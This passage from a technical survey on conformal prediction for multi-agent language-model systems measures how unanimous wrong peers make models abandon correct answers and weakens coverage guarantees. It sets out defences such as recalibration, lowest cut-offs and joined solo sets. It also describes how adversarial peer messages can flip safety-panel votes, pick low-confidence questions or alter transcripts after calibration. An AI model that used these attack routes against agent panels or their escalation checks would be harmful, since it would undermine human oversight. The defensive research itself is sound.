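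A developer can calculate the flip rate from the answers alone, so it also works for models that do not provide probabilities. When probabilities are available, it is better to use the flip rate to shorten a long list of candidates and then measure coverage directly.

The table gives the results for the four core models, over all three seeds.

| Model | Flip rate | Average solo probability of the correct answer | Average fall with wrong peers | Coverage with wrong peers, own cut-off |
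|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.2% | 0.753 | 0.151 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 0.612 | 0.226 | about 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 0.583 | 0.384 | about 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 0.765 | 0.747 | 61% |

Models with higher flip rates have lower coverage, although the gap between Mistral and Llama is too small to mean much. Confidence when answering alone would not have distinguished the best model from the worst, since Gemma and Qwen start from almost the same average probability. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model when answering alone, but its coverage was only 63% with wrong peers.

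The ranking changes on the questions just above the cut-off, where Mistral kept 76.3% coverage and Gemma kept 70.6%. A developer who cares most about hard questions might therefore prefer Mistral.

### How far to trust the ranking

Hu and Su checked the test with rank correlations, which are +1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when they put them in reverse order. They used two sets of six models and gave each model its own cut-off. The first set comes from the wider test on seven task types. The second consists of the four core models plus the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, tested on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

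| Measure | Correlation with coverage under wrong peers, two datasets | The same, seven task types |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | −0.89 | −0.71 |
| Average fall in the correct answer's probability | −0.89 | −0.49 |
| Average solo probability of the correct answer | −0.20 | +0.37 |
| Solo accuracy | −0.20 | +0.37 |

The flip rate ranks the models well in both sets, but solo confidence and solo accuracy do not. The sign of their correlation changes between the sets.

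Six models is a small sample, however. By chance alone, 12 of their 720 possible orders (1.7%) would give a correlation of −0.89 or stronger, and 49 (6.8%) would give −0.71 or stronger. The models are also related, because three of the six in each set are different sizes of Qwen2.5. Hu and Su consider four model families too few to settle even the ranking.

They also decline to name a safe flip rate. With six models, an apparent limit can easily arise by chance. If coverage were unrelated to flip rate, 259 of the 720 possible orderings (36%) would have at least one flip rate where every model below it had better coverage than every model above it. A limit would also depend on the prompt, the number of peers and the questions.

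The small number of models also weakens the finding that accuracy is unrelated to resistance. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger group, the more accurate models held their answers better. Soffer and colleagues found no significant relation across 12 models when they answered directly, but when the models reasoned first, both size and solo accuracy predicted how often they conformed. Accuracy probably helps predict resistance, but not well enough to replace a test with peers.

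A developer may not have enough questions with known answers from the intended task, so it matters whether the test still works when run on a different task. Hu and Su measured the flip rate on one task type and compared it with coverage on another, for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven types. The median correlation was −0.49, and 35 pairs had the expected negative sign. This was only slightly weaker than the median of −0.60 within a single task type.

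The correlation varied widely between pairs of tasks. Flip rates on MMLU-Pro put the models in exactly the reverse order of their coverage on ARC-Challenge, but flip rates on ARC-Challenge had a correlation of only −0.31 with coverage on tracking shuffled objects. The test failed for geometric shapes, where models with higher flip rates tended to have better coverage, even when the flip rates came from the same task (+0.71). Hu and Su report a very small p-value for the 35 of 42 pairs, but their calculation treats the pairs as independent even though they all use the same six models. Testing on the intended task is still safer when questions for it exist.

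### What a changed answer measures

Models change some answers even without seeing their peers'. Copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. To separate this from peer influence, Hao and colleagues had each copy reconsider the same initial answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The experiment covered 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

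The share of changed answers rose to 46.9% when the copies saw each other's answers and to 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing answers (55.1%) were on pairs where the copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when alone and then switched to one a peer had given. That happened in 960 of the 3,277 stable cases (29.3%).

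Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answers alone from the rate after it sees its peers' answers would not be an adequate substitute. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers alone but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so the subtraction would give a negative peer effect. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

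Qu and colleagues have a comparable baseline for the four core models, in which all six peers say that they are unsure.

| Model | Answers changed, unsure peers | Answers changed, wrong peers | Correct answers abandoned, wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected, correct peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 21.1% | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.3% | 68.5% | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 76.7% | 79.6% | 59.0% |
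| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 87.6% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

Qwen rarely changes its answer unless its peers name one, so nearly all of its high rate of changing answers comes from seeing theirs. Mistral and Llama change more than 40% of their answers even when no peer names one. The cause of the changes makes no difference to coverage, but a developer who doesn't test the model with peers that name no answer may mistake an unstable model for one that follows its peers.

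The choice of questions can reverse a comparison between two models. Qwen3-Plus conformed, by Hao and colleagues' definition, in about 39% of its stable cases and GPT-4o in 29%, but each model was tested on the questions where its own copies disagreed. Both models also faced the same 14,055 cases that both had first answered correctly, with three anonymous peers backing a wrong answer and one backing the right one. In these cases, Qwen3-Plus abandoned 2.9% of its answers and GPT-4o abandoned 5.1%. Candidate models should therefore answer the same questions with the same peer transcript.

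### Certainty offers limited protection

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested how uncertainty affects how readily a model switches answers, using seven models, one of them commercial (GPT-5.4). They asked a model each ten-option question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and called the model certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then had it answer a four-option version, suggested a further wrong option, and asked it to choose between that and its own answer.

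| Questions | All seven models, certain | All seven models, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |

Models switched more often when they were uncertain, but they also switched when they were certain. In medical diagnosis, Gemma 3 27B changed 39.9% of its answers on questions where all 100 samples had agreed. Models switched more often when they had found the suggested answer plausible themselves, or when the prompt attributed it to an expert. The suggestion came from a single user, not a group of agents, and the models answered without reasoning first, so these rates do not apply to a debate.

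Hao and colleagues found confidence even less useful when they tried to predict which correct, stable answers GPT-4o would give up. The numbers of peers on each side predicted this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence and the other measures that ignored the peers scored 0.48. This result may differ from Guo and colleagues' partly because Hao and colleagues had already removed the answers GPT-4o changed on its own, which were probably its least certain ones.

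### Resistance also blocks corrections

In the table of Qu and colleagues' results, Gemma is best at keeping its correct answers but also corrects the fewest wrong ones. When six peers gave the correct answer, Gemma corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers, while Qwen corrected 98.2%. Across all four models, the better a model keeps its correct answers, the fewer wrong ones it corrects. A developer who picks the most resistant model gets a steadier coverage guarantee but may gain little from showing it other agents' answers.

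Qu and colleagues point out that part of the asymmetry they found between misleading and correcting models may come from the questions, because those a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. The peers in their study also gave no reasons, and an answer without reasons may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not to help it solve a hard problem.

Hao and colleagues found the opposite using real answers from copies of GPT-4o. When at least one peer had a correct answer, agents adopted a correct answer in 33.1% of cases and a wrong one in 24.4%, after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's own answer. The two studies used different models and different peers, so neither result is likely to hold generally. Agents also often have no correct peer to learn from. In Hao and colleagues' data, 49.2% of stable wrong answers had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

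The gain for the group was smaller still. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the initial answers and 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. For this model and a single round, having the agents read each other's reasoning instead gave the same 77.35% accuracy but used 57% more tokens.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Asking a model to think step by step reduces conformity. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the share of correct answers that models abandoned when their peers were wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%. Soffer and colleagues found a drop from 13.3% to 6.7%.

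The prompt also made the models accept fewer corrections in Qu and colleagues' tests. The researchers suggest that a model relies on the reasoning it has already written, which stays in the conversation and supports its first answer, right or wrong. Asking the model to reflect after it had seen the peers' answers had a similar effect, and the models mostly went back to their first answer. The rate of abandoned correct answers fell to 41.2%, but the rate of corrections by unanimous correct peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

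Hussain and Nielbo's results are more favourable to reasoning. On the MMLU subjects where their models could reliably work out the answer, reasoning was the only remedy that made models better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones. Their models were also larger than Qu and colleagues'. Reasoning may help only when the model is good enough at the task to tell correct peers from wrong ones.

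Hao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to change its answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others had chosen differently. When they used the answer key to find correct answers at high risk of being changed, the instruction raised accuracy in those cases from 42.5% to 57.1%. Without the answer key, which a working system would not have, they applied the instruction to the fifth of cases in which GPT-4o seemed most likely to follow its peers. Harmful changes then fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

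Guo and colleagues propose different training for switches made under certainty and better knowledge for the rest, but they tested neither. None of these studies measured how a prompt affects coverage. A prompt changes the scores, so a developer who adds one has to recompute the cut-off with the prompt in place.

### Mixing models

Combining several models helps when their errors differ, because one model's mistake can offset another's. A shared transcript removes much of this benefit. When wrong peers lower the correct answer's probability in every model, averaging the models does not offset the drop. With wrong peers, the four core models' average probability for the correct answer falls by 0.377, from 0.678 to 0.301.

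The 75.7% coverage of Hu and Su's pooled predictor fits this, since the four models individually averaged 76.1% in the same run. Pooling was about as resistant to peers' answers as the average model, and Gemma alone would have done much better.

Votes can do worse than averages. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models label content safe or unsafe on six datasets of 200 items each. Each model judged an item alone and then again after a message from six simulated peers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item when at least four of the six models voted "unsafe". The table shows how often harmless content was flagged.

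| What the models saw | Average model | Majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

Voting roughly halved the false alarms at first and made them universal at the end. The arithmetic of voting explains this. If each of six models errs independently with probability p, at least four of them err with probability

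15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

The vote's error rate is 1.7% at p = 0.20, so voting removes most errors, but it rises to 97% at p = 0.875. It equals a single model's error rate at about p = 0.65, and above that point voting adds errors. The actual panel reached 100% because the models' rates differed and several were close to 100%.

The last column also shows that the message could worsen the vote's result just by raising each model's error rate, without adding correlation between their errors. A developer who checks only whether the models' errors are correlated could therefore miss the problem.

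The same panels made few of the opposite errors. The average model missed 8.2% of harmful items when the peers abstained and 22.1% when they called the items safe, but the panel's misses rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Four of the six models followed nearly every push towards "unsafe", but only one often followed a push towards "safe", and one model cannot decide the vote alone. A mixed panel can therefore protect against peers if most of its members resist them. Choosing models from different developers does not ensure that most will resist, since Hu and Qu's panel spanned five model families.

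Models also share errors when they answer alone. If their errors had been independent, the solo vote would have flagged 8.6% of harmless items instead of 21.6%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Collecting the votes before the models see each other's answers at least keeps these shared errors from growing.

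### Newer models

Recent measurements give no simple rule for picking a newer model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority, compared with 39% on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The rates were 25% for a Gemma model and 90% for a Llama model, although the Llama prompts had a different format. Hu and Qu also found that commercial models varied substantially on their safety test.

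All of these studies measure changed answers or verdicts. Hu and Su's appears to be the only published work that measures conformal coverage when models read peers' answers. No such coverage measurement seems to exist for any current frontier model or any model trained to reason at length.

Repeated sampling, which Guo and colleagues used, can replace missing answer probabilities only when those probabilities are not too small. A hundred samples cannot distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero, and three of the four core models had cut-offs below 0.0005. If a frontier model is confidently wrong as often as these were, a developer would need to take thousands of samples per question, or have the model write out its probabilities, to learn how much coverage it loses.

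## Recalibrating on answers given after seeing peers

A developer who keeps the same models can instead compute a new cut-off from answers the model gave after seeing peers' answers. This restores coverage but makes the prediction sets larger. Reweighting the calibration questions, the standard fix for a mismatch between calibration and use, does not reduce the loss of coverage that Hu and Su measured.

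### Why reweighting fails

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift, and *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for that problem. Tibshirani and colleagues, who introduced it, give each calibration question a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration.

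A kind of question that is twice as common in use therefore counts double. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

share of question i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new question. Its own share, w(x) over the same total, goes to an infinitely high score, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

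Suppose that five of the 19 calibration questions in the running example are about law, including the two on which the model did worst, and that law questions are three times as common in use, relative to the rest, as they are in the calibration set. Each law question then gets a weight of 3 and each other question a weight of 1. For a new law question, the total weight is 14 + 15 + 3 = 32, where the last 3 is the new question's own weight. Scores up to 0.88 have 26/32 of the weight, or 81%, which is too little. Scores up to 0.96 have 29/32, or 91%, which is enough. The cut-off therefore moves from 0.12 to 0.04 to allow for the harder mix of questions.

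Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated ratio. To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and used its odds as the weight, which requires no correct answers for the new cases.

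Unequal weights make the result less stable. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 14 for the 19 questions in the law example.

Weighting doesn't help against wrong peers, because every weight is 1 when the questions are unchanged. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that with equal weights, the method reduces to the ordinary rank rule. Hu and Su confirmed this on their data, where weighted and unweighted calibration gave identical coverage, even when the weights came from an oracle that knew which questions would face wrong peers.

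They explain the result by saying that whether a question is attacked doesn't depend on the question. But their own attackers pick the questions the model is least sure about. The conclusion still holds, because the weights correct for how often each question occurs, which an attack doesn't change.

If the developer counts the transcript as part of the input, weighting could work, but only if the calibration prompts cover every kind of transcript that can occur in use. The developer would also need to know how often each kind occurs in use relative to calibration. This ratio is hard to estimate for whole prompts, which vary in many more ways than the wing data, with its five input variables. When a simple variable drives the whole shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the ratio for that variable alone. For transcripts, this variable could be the number of peers who agree, as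 long as the peers' wording and everything else about the transcripts stay the same.

Hu and Su object that the ratio does not exist here, because an attacker can change the transcripts after the developer has estimated it. As with calibration on debates, the objection is weaker in a closed system.

### A cut-off from answers under pressure

Recalibration works by making the 20 scores comparable again. The developer shows the model the calibration questions with the kind of peer transcript it will see in use, records the probabilities of the correct answers, and computes the cut-off from those. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to live agents by calibrating on whole debates.

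Suppose we ask the model the 19 calibration questions again with six wrong peers, and the two lowest probabilities it gives to a correct answer are now 0.01 and 0.05. The new cut-off at α = 0.10 is 0.05. On the question where the peers all chose B, the set now contains B (0.86) and the correct answer, A (0.09), so the system asks a person instead of acting on B.

Hu and Su did this with the pooled predictor. The table compares the result with the solo cut-off, at α = 0.10.

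| | Solo cut-off, no peers | Solo cut-off, wrong peers | New cut-off, wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.009 |
| Marginal coverage | 90.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Coverage in the second-lowest tenth by solo confidence | 87.3% | 47.4% | 83.9% |
| Average set, of four options | not reported | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Questions on which the system acts alone | 44.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

Marginal coverage returns to its target, as the rank argument implies. Coverage in the weak band is not guaranteed, but it also recovers, to within 3.4 points of its solo level.

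The new cut-off does not make the models better at resisting their peers. It lets in answers with a probability as low as 0.009, so the sets are larger and the system acts alone on only 3.6% of questions, or about five of the 150 test questions in a typical split. Hu and Su conclude that recalibration gains coverage by escalating almost everything, and they compare the 3.6% with the 44.6% before any peers appeared. But wrong peers had already reduced the share to 9.2% under the solo cut-off, so recalibration itself lowers it by only 5.6 percentage points.

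The larger drawback may be on questions where the peers are right or absent. A developer who cannot identify these questions has to use 0.009 for them too, although 0.103 would be enough for solo answers. The paper does not report the set sizes or the share of autonomous actions for that case.

### Which labels the developer needs

Hu and Su do not count recalibration as a standard repair, because the defender would have to know in advance which questions the adversary will attack. They argue that a defender who could label those questions would already have detected the attack and could drop the questions.

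The developer has the answer key for the calibration set and writes its transcripts, so they always know which peers are wrong. The missing labels become a problem when a new question arrives and the developer has to choose a cut-off for it.

The transcript shows whether the peers are unanimous, and running the model once more without the transcript shows whether they differ from its solo answer, but neither shows whether the peers are wrong. Dropping every question on which unanimous peers contradict the model would also discard the cases in which they correct it, which are a main reason for having peers.

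The developer can instead treat all these questions as one group with its own cut-off. Coverage in the group is then 90%, but only if the peers are right as often as they were in the calibration data. In an invented example with 1,000 questions on which unanimous peers contradict the solo answer, the cut-off covers 98% of the questions where the peers are right and 58% of those where they are wrong, so coverage falls if the peers are wrong more often.

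| | Calibration | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Peers right | 800 questions, 784 covered | 500 questions, 490 covered |
| Peers wrong | 200 questions, 116 covered | 500 questions, 290 covered |
| Coverage | 90% | 78% |

Between the two columns, only the share of wrong peers changes, from 20% to 50%, and coverage drops by 12 points. The model, the questions and the kinds of transcript are the same. Peers also contradict the model just as often, so counting disagreements would not reveal the drop.

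If the developer learns the new share of questions with wrong peers, for instance by having people check a sample of recent questions, weighting becomes useful. Wrong peers are now 2.5 times as common as in calibration and right peers 0.625 times as common, so each calibration question with wrong peers should count four times as much as one with right peers. This weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640.

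The new question also needs a weight, which depends on whether its peers are wrong. This is unknown, but the procedure tests each option separately, as if that option were correct. The weight is therefore 1 when it tests the peers' answer, because the peers then count as right, and 4 when it tests any other option. The general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues allows weights that depend on the answer, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same strategy for label shift, a change in how often each answer is correct.

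A developer who cannot learn the share can compute the cut-off from the 200 wrong-peer questions alone. This cut-off covers at least 90% of cases with wrong peers and, because it is lower than the old one, at least 98% of cases with right peers. Coverage therefore stays above the target whatever the share. The same cut-off applies to the whole group, so a developer who accepts larger sets across the group needs no labels in use. Hu and Su's objection is correct only for a developer who wants to use the lower cut-off just on attacked questions.

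### Calibrating for several known conditions

Doula and Mühlhäuser studied a similar problem without any peers. They define inference-time model shift as a change in the distribution of scores caused by the settings used to run a model, while the questions and the trained model stay the same. They varied temperature, where a lower value makes the probabilities more extreme, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. They tested all 12 combinations of four temperatures and three number formats on eight small language models.

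The left half of the table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options, with a coverage target of 90% and models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The right half averages over all four temperatures, also at 4-bit precision. All figures are averages over the eight models.

| Source of the cut-off | Coverage at 0.5 | Average set at 0.5 | Coverage over four temperatures | Average set over four temperatures |
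|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setting in use | 90.2% | 7.1 | 90.1% | 7.1 |
| Another setting, average | 63.9% | 4.0 | 84.2% | 6.7 |
| Another setting, worst case | 50.8% | 2.6 | 71.9% | 4.9 |
| All settings pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 | 89.7% | 7.5 |
| The setting with the largest threshold | 91.9% | 7.5 | 97.9% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage rule | 97.1% | 8.6 | 99.3% | 9.2 |

The mismatched sets are small as well as unreliable, as they were when the peers were wrong. But a mismatch does not always lower coverage. When Qwen2.5-7B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (the DBPedia-14 benchmark) at the same low temperature, its coverage was 90.8% with the matching cut-off and averaged 94.6% with mismatched cut-offs.

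**Pooled calibration** combines the scores from all settings and computes one cut-off. Like a shared cut-off for several models, it guarantees coverage only for the mixture, which has to be the same in use as in calibration. In the table, pooled coverage is 89.7% over the four temperatures, almost exactly on target, but 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5 alone. The example with two shares of wrong peers fails for the same reason.

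**The largest-threshold rule** takes the score threshold for each setting and always applies the largest, which is equivalent to applying the lowest cut-off on the probability. In any setting, that setting's own threshold would give at least 90% coverage. The largest threshold is at least as high, so the set keeps every answer that the setting's own threshold would have kept, and coverage can't be lower. Since this holds for every setting, coverage is at least 90% for any mixture of them.

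The rule enlarges the prediction sets by an amount that depends on the model's temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the sets average 7.5 options, against 7.1 with the matching threshold, because the thresholds needed at that temperature are already close to the largest. Across all temperatures, the average is 8.9 options, against 7.1 with matching thresholds. Most of the extra options therefore go to questions that did not need the larger threshold.

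**The two-stage rule** tries to save some of these options by working out which settings are plausible for each question.

1. Divide the calibration data into two halves. From the first half, compute a threshold for every setting at a stricter error level of 0.05.
2. For each question, count how many options the set would contain under each of the 12 thresholds.
3. On part of the second half, train a simple classifier to recognise the setting from these 12 counts.
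4. Use the rest of the second half to calibrate a prediction set of settings, which contains the true one at least 95% of the time.
5. For a new question, apply the largest threshold among the settings in that set. If the set is empty, use the largest of all.

The rule misses the correct answer only if the true setting is absent from the set of plausible ones or if that setting's own threshold would also have missed the answer. Each happens at most 5% of the time, so the rule misses at most 10% of the time, as promised. This guarantee is an average over settings, unlike that of the largest-threshold rule, so coverage in a particular setting can be below 90%.

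On MMLU-Pro, the two-stage rule produced larger sets than the simpler rule in both halves of the table, and for two of the eight models it kept nearly every option. Doula and Mühlhäuser attribute this to the divided error level, which makes every threshold in step 1 stricter. The two-stage rule did better on DBPedia-14. Averaged over temperatures, its sets contained 3.4 of the 14 categories, compared with 4.4 for the largest-threshold sets, and both had coverage of about 95% to 96%. Inferring the setting can therefore make the sets smaller, but a developer would have to test it on the intended task.

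### From temperatures to peers

Peer conditions could replace temperatures. The developer would write transcripts for the calibration questions with peers absent, divided, unanimously right or unanimously wrong, compute a cut-off for each condition, and use the lowest. In Hu and Su's core run, the lowest would almost certainly come from the unanimous-wrong condition, since coverage rose in the other peer conditions. The rule would then amount to using the recalibrated cut-off on every question.

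The developer can use a less conservative version because the transcript shows whether there are peers and whether they agree. The developer then needs only the lowest cut-off among the conditions that fit the transcript. A model answering alone keeps its solo cut-off, and the lower one applies when the peers are unanimous. The proof still holds because the true condition is always among those that fit. The benefit could be small in practice, though, because the agents in Wang and colleagues' debates ended up unanimous on 4,020 of 4,158 questions.

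The two-stage rule probably helps less here. It uses set sizes to identify the condition, but a model that has confidently adopted its peers' answer returns a small set whether the peers are right or wrong. If the classifier cannot separate these two conditions, both remain plausible and the lowest cut-off applies again.

Each method relies on something that an adversary could change after calibration.

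| Method | What has to stay the same | What an adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The frequencies behind the weights | Change the transcripts once the weights are fixed |
| Pooled calibration | The share of each peer condition | Make the peers wrong more often |
| Lowest cut-off | The questions and transcripts within each condition | Write more persuasive transcripts, or choose which questions to attack |
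| Two-stage rule | The shares, the questions and transcripts, and the link between set sizes and conditions | Any of the above, or make one condition look like another |

The lowest cut-off needs the fewest assumptions, since the share of wrong peers can change freely, but its guarantee can fail when an attacker chooses the questions. One attacker that Hu and Su simulated had no answer key. It queried the pooled predictor without peers, then attacked the tenth of the questions on which the predictor was least confident. Under the solo cut-off, coverage on those questions fell about 40 points, from 92.2% to 51.9%, compared with a fall of 14.3 points when the attacked questions were random. A cut-off computed from wrong peers on all questions guarantees 90% coverage for a random question, but not for questions picked this way. The developer could calibrate low-confidence questions as a separate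 group, but would then have less data for each cut-off.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's rules have apparently not yet been tried on peer conditions. The settings those rules cover, such as temperature, are easier to list than transcripts and are not chosen to defeat a cut-off, as peer messages might be. Hu and Su list worst-case conditioning and calibration on a mixture of synthetic peer contexts among the repairs still to be tested. Their experiment recorded answer probabilities for the same questions answered alone and under six peer conditions, so a first comparison of pooled calibration and the lowest cut-off would need no new model runs.

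## Keeping a guarantee when peers' behaviour cannot be predicted

Recalibration works when the developer can write calibration transcripts that resemble the ones the model will read in use. Sometimes this is impossible because the other agents are new, belong to someone else or pass on messages from an attacker. The developer can then base the guarantee on the solo answer, allow for every shift up to a certain size, adjust the error level as correct answers come in, or test whether new cases still resemble the calibration set. Nobody appears to have tested any of these approaches on language models that read peers' answers, so most of what follows applies their formulas to Hu and Su's measurements.

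### Certifying the solo answer

The simplest procedure is to first ask the model without peers, compute the prediction set with the solo cut-off, and store it before the model sees any message from another agent. The stored set has the promised coverage because the model produces its scores in the same way during calibration and in use. Peers' later messages can't change the stored set.

The developer can also let the model read its peers' answers, compute a second set with the same cut-off, and keep every answer that appears in either set. This joined set covers at least as often as the solo set because it contains every answer in the solo set.

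1. Whenever the solo set contains the correct answer, the joined set contains it too.
2. Therefore P(joined set contains the correct answer) ≥ P(solo set contains it) ≥ 1 − α.

This derivation requires only that the new questions be exchangeable with the calibration questions. It holds however the peers behave, even if they are wrong, collude or know the cut-off.

Hu and Su did not test joined sets, but the coverage of such sets can be calculated from their counts of questions that enter and leave coverage. In one run with a shared cut-off, the solo sets covered 90.1% of questions and wrong peers brought another 3.2% into coverage, so the joined sets would have covered 93.3%.

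| What the peers answer | Solo set | Set after reading the peers | Joined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same wrong answer | 90.1% | 73.5% | 93.3% |
| They disagree | 90.1% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| All give the correct answer | 90.1% | 93.5% | 97.4% |

The joined set also prevents the wrong actions that Hu and Su counted in 12.1% of the cases where peers had moved the pooled predictor's top answer from right to wrong. In all these cases the correct answer was the solo top answer, so it was in the solo set and is therefore in the joined set.

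The system can still act wrongly if the model was confidently wrong from the start, but the solo guarantee limits such cases to 10% of questions on average at α = 0.10.

An attacker who picks the questions on which the model is least confident gains little, because joined sets would keep at least the 92.2% coverage that the solo sets had on those questions, instead of falling to 51.9%.

Joining the two sets prevents peers from helping the system decide. In the 19-question example, the solo set is {A, B}. If six peers all choose the correct answer, A, the set computed afterwards may shrink to {A}, but the joined set is still {A, B} and the question goes to a person. If the solo set is {B} and correct peers add A, the joined set is {A, B} and the question again goes to a person. A system that acts only on single-answer sets therefore never acts on a question it would have escalated alone, and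 it acts less often overall. With wrong peers, the pooled predictor would act on at most 9.2% of questions using joined sets, compared with 44.6% using solo sets.

Joined sets are probably not much larger than solo sets when the peers agree, though nobody has published the actual sizes. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments with four unanimous wrong peers, models that abandoned their answer switched to the peers' option 83.6% of the time on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA. In most of these cases, the peers' option would be the only addition to the set.

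The solo set is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants automation. A developer who wants a shortlist for a reviewer may prefer the joined set, because it keeps corrections that the solo set would lose. Both need an extra model call if the system doesn't already collect solo answers, and both require that other agents haven't written or altered the question. A wrong answer that reaches the model through a shared memory or a retrieved document affects the "solo" answer too.

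### Allowing for any shift up to a fixed size

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the scores in use differ from the calibration scores by no more than a stated amount. In general, the further the data are from exchangeable, the more coverage can fall. A 2023 paper by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani bounds the loss of coverage by a distance from exchangeability, and Hu and Su describe their proposition as a special case of this result.

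Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the size of a shift with two numbers. A share ρ of the scores may change by any amount, and every other score may move by at most ε. To keep the promised coverage under the worst such shift, the developer raises the threshold on the score to

threshold = the score at level (1 − α + ρ) of the calibration scores + ε,

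with a small correction for the number of questions. With 1,000 calibration questions, α = 0.10, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0, the corrected formula takes the 952nd score instead of the 901st. The calculation needs no data beyond the ordinary calibration set, but the developer has to know ρ and ε. If ρ is as large as α, the level reaches 1 and the procedure has to keep every answer.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on images. In two of their three datasets, they created the shift by adding noise and corrupting up to 5% of the labels, so they could set ρ to the corrupted share. For the third, photographs from wildlife cameras, they tried a range of values. The smallest sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 animal classes. Picking values this way requires correct answers from the shifted data, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

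#### Applying the bound to wrong peers

When ε = 0, ρ is an upper bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In Hu and Su's core run, the probability that the correct answer's score was at or below the solo threshold fell by 0.161 when the peers were wrong, so the distance, and therefore ρ, must be at least 0.161. The required level is then at least 0.90 + 0.161 = 1.061. A level above 1 is impossible, so every answer stays in the set.

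A weaker promise, such as 80%, would not work, although the 0.161 alone leaves that possibility open. They also measured a drop of 0.377 in the average probability of the correct answer. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the average vertical gap between the two score curves is also 0.377, so the gap must be at least that large somewhere. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.377. With ε = 0, the sets would have to include everything if the developer promised 62.3% coverage or more.

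A positive ε does not help with this score. If at most a share ρ of the scores change freely and the others move by at most ε, the average score can rise by no more than

ρ × 1 + (1 − ρ) × ε.

ε must exceed about 0.31 to explain a rise of 0.377 with ρ below 0.10. Adding ε to the score threshold lowers the probability cut-off by the same amount, and the cut-offs were only 0.0004 for the shared rule and 0.103 for the pooled predictor. Subtracting 0.31 from either makes it negative, so again every answer stays in the prediction set.

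The method would return full sets even for Gemma-2-9B, whose coverage did not fall. Wrong peers lowered the model's probability for the correct answer by 0.151 on average, so ε would have to be at least 0.057. The model's cut-off was 0.0005. The bound allows for changes anywhere in the score distribution, including those that never cross the cut-off.

Aolaritei and colleagues score answers by the negative logarithm of their probability, which ranks them in the same way and gives the same ordinary prediction sets. On this scale, the probability cut-off is divided by e^ε instead of having ε subtracted from it, so ε can be larger without the cut-off reaching zero. An ε of about 2.4 would lower the pooled predictor's cut-off from 0.103 to 0.009, the value Hu and Su obtained by recalibrating with wrong peers. But a developer would have to measure the effect of those peers to know to choose 2.4,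 and could then simply recalibrate. The logarithm also leaves the result for ε = 0 unchanged, because total variation does not depend on the scale.

#### Adding a margin to predicted conditions

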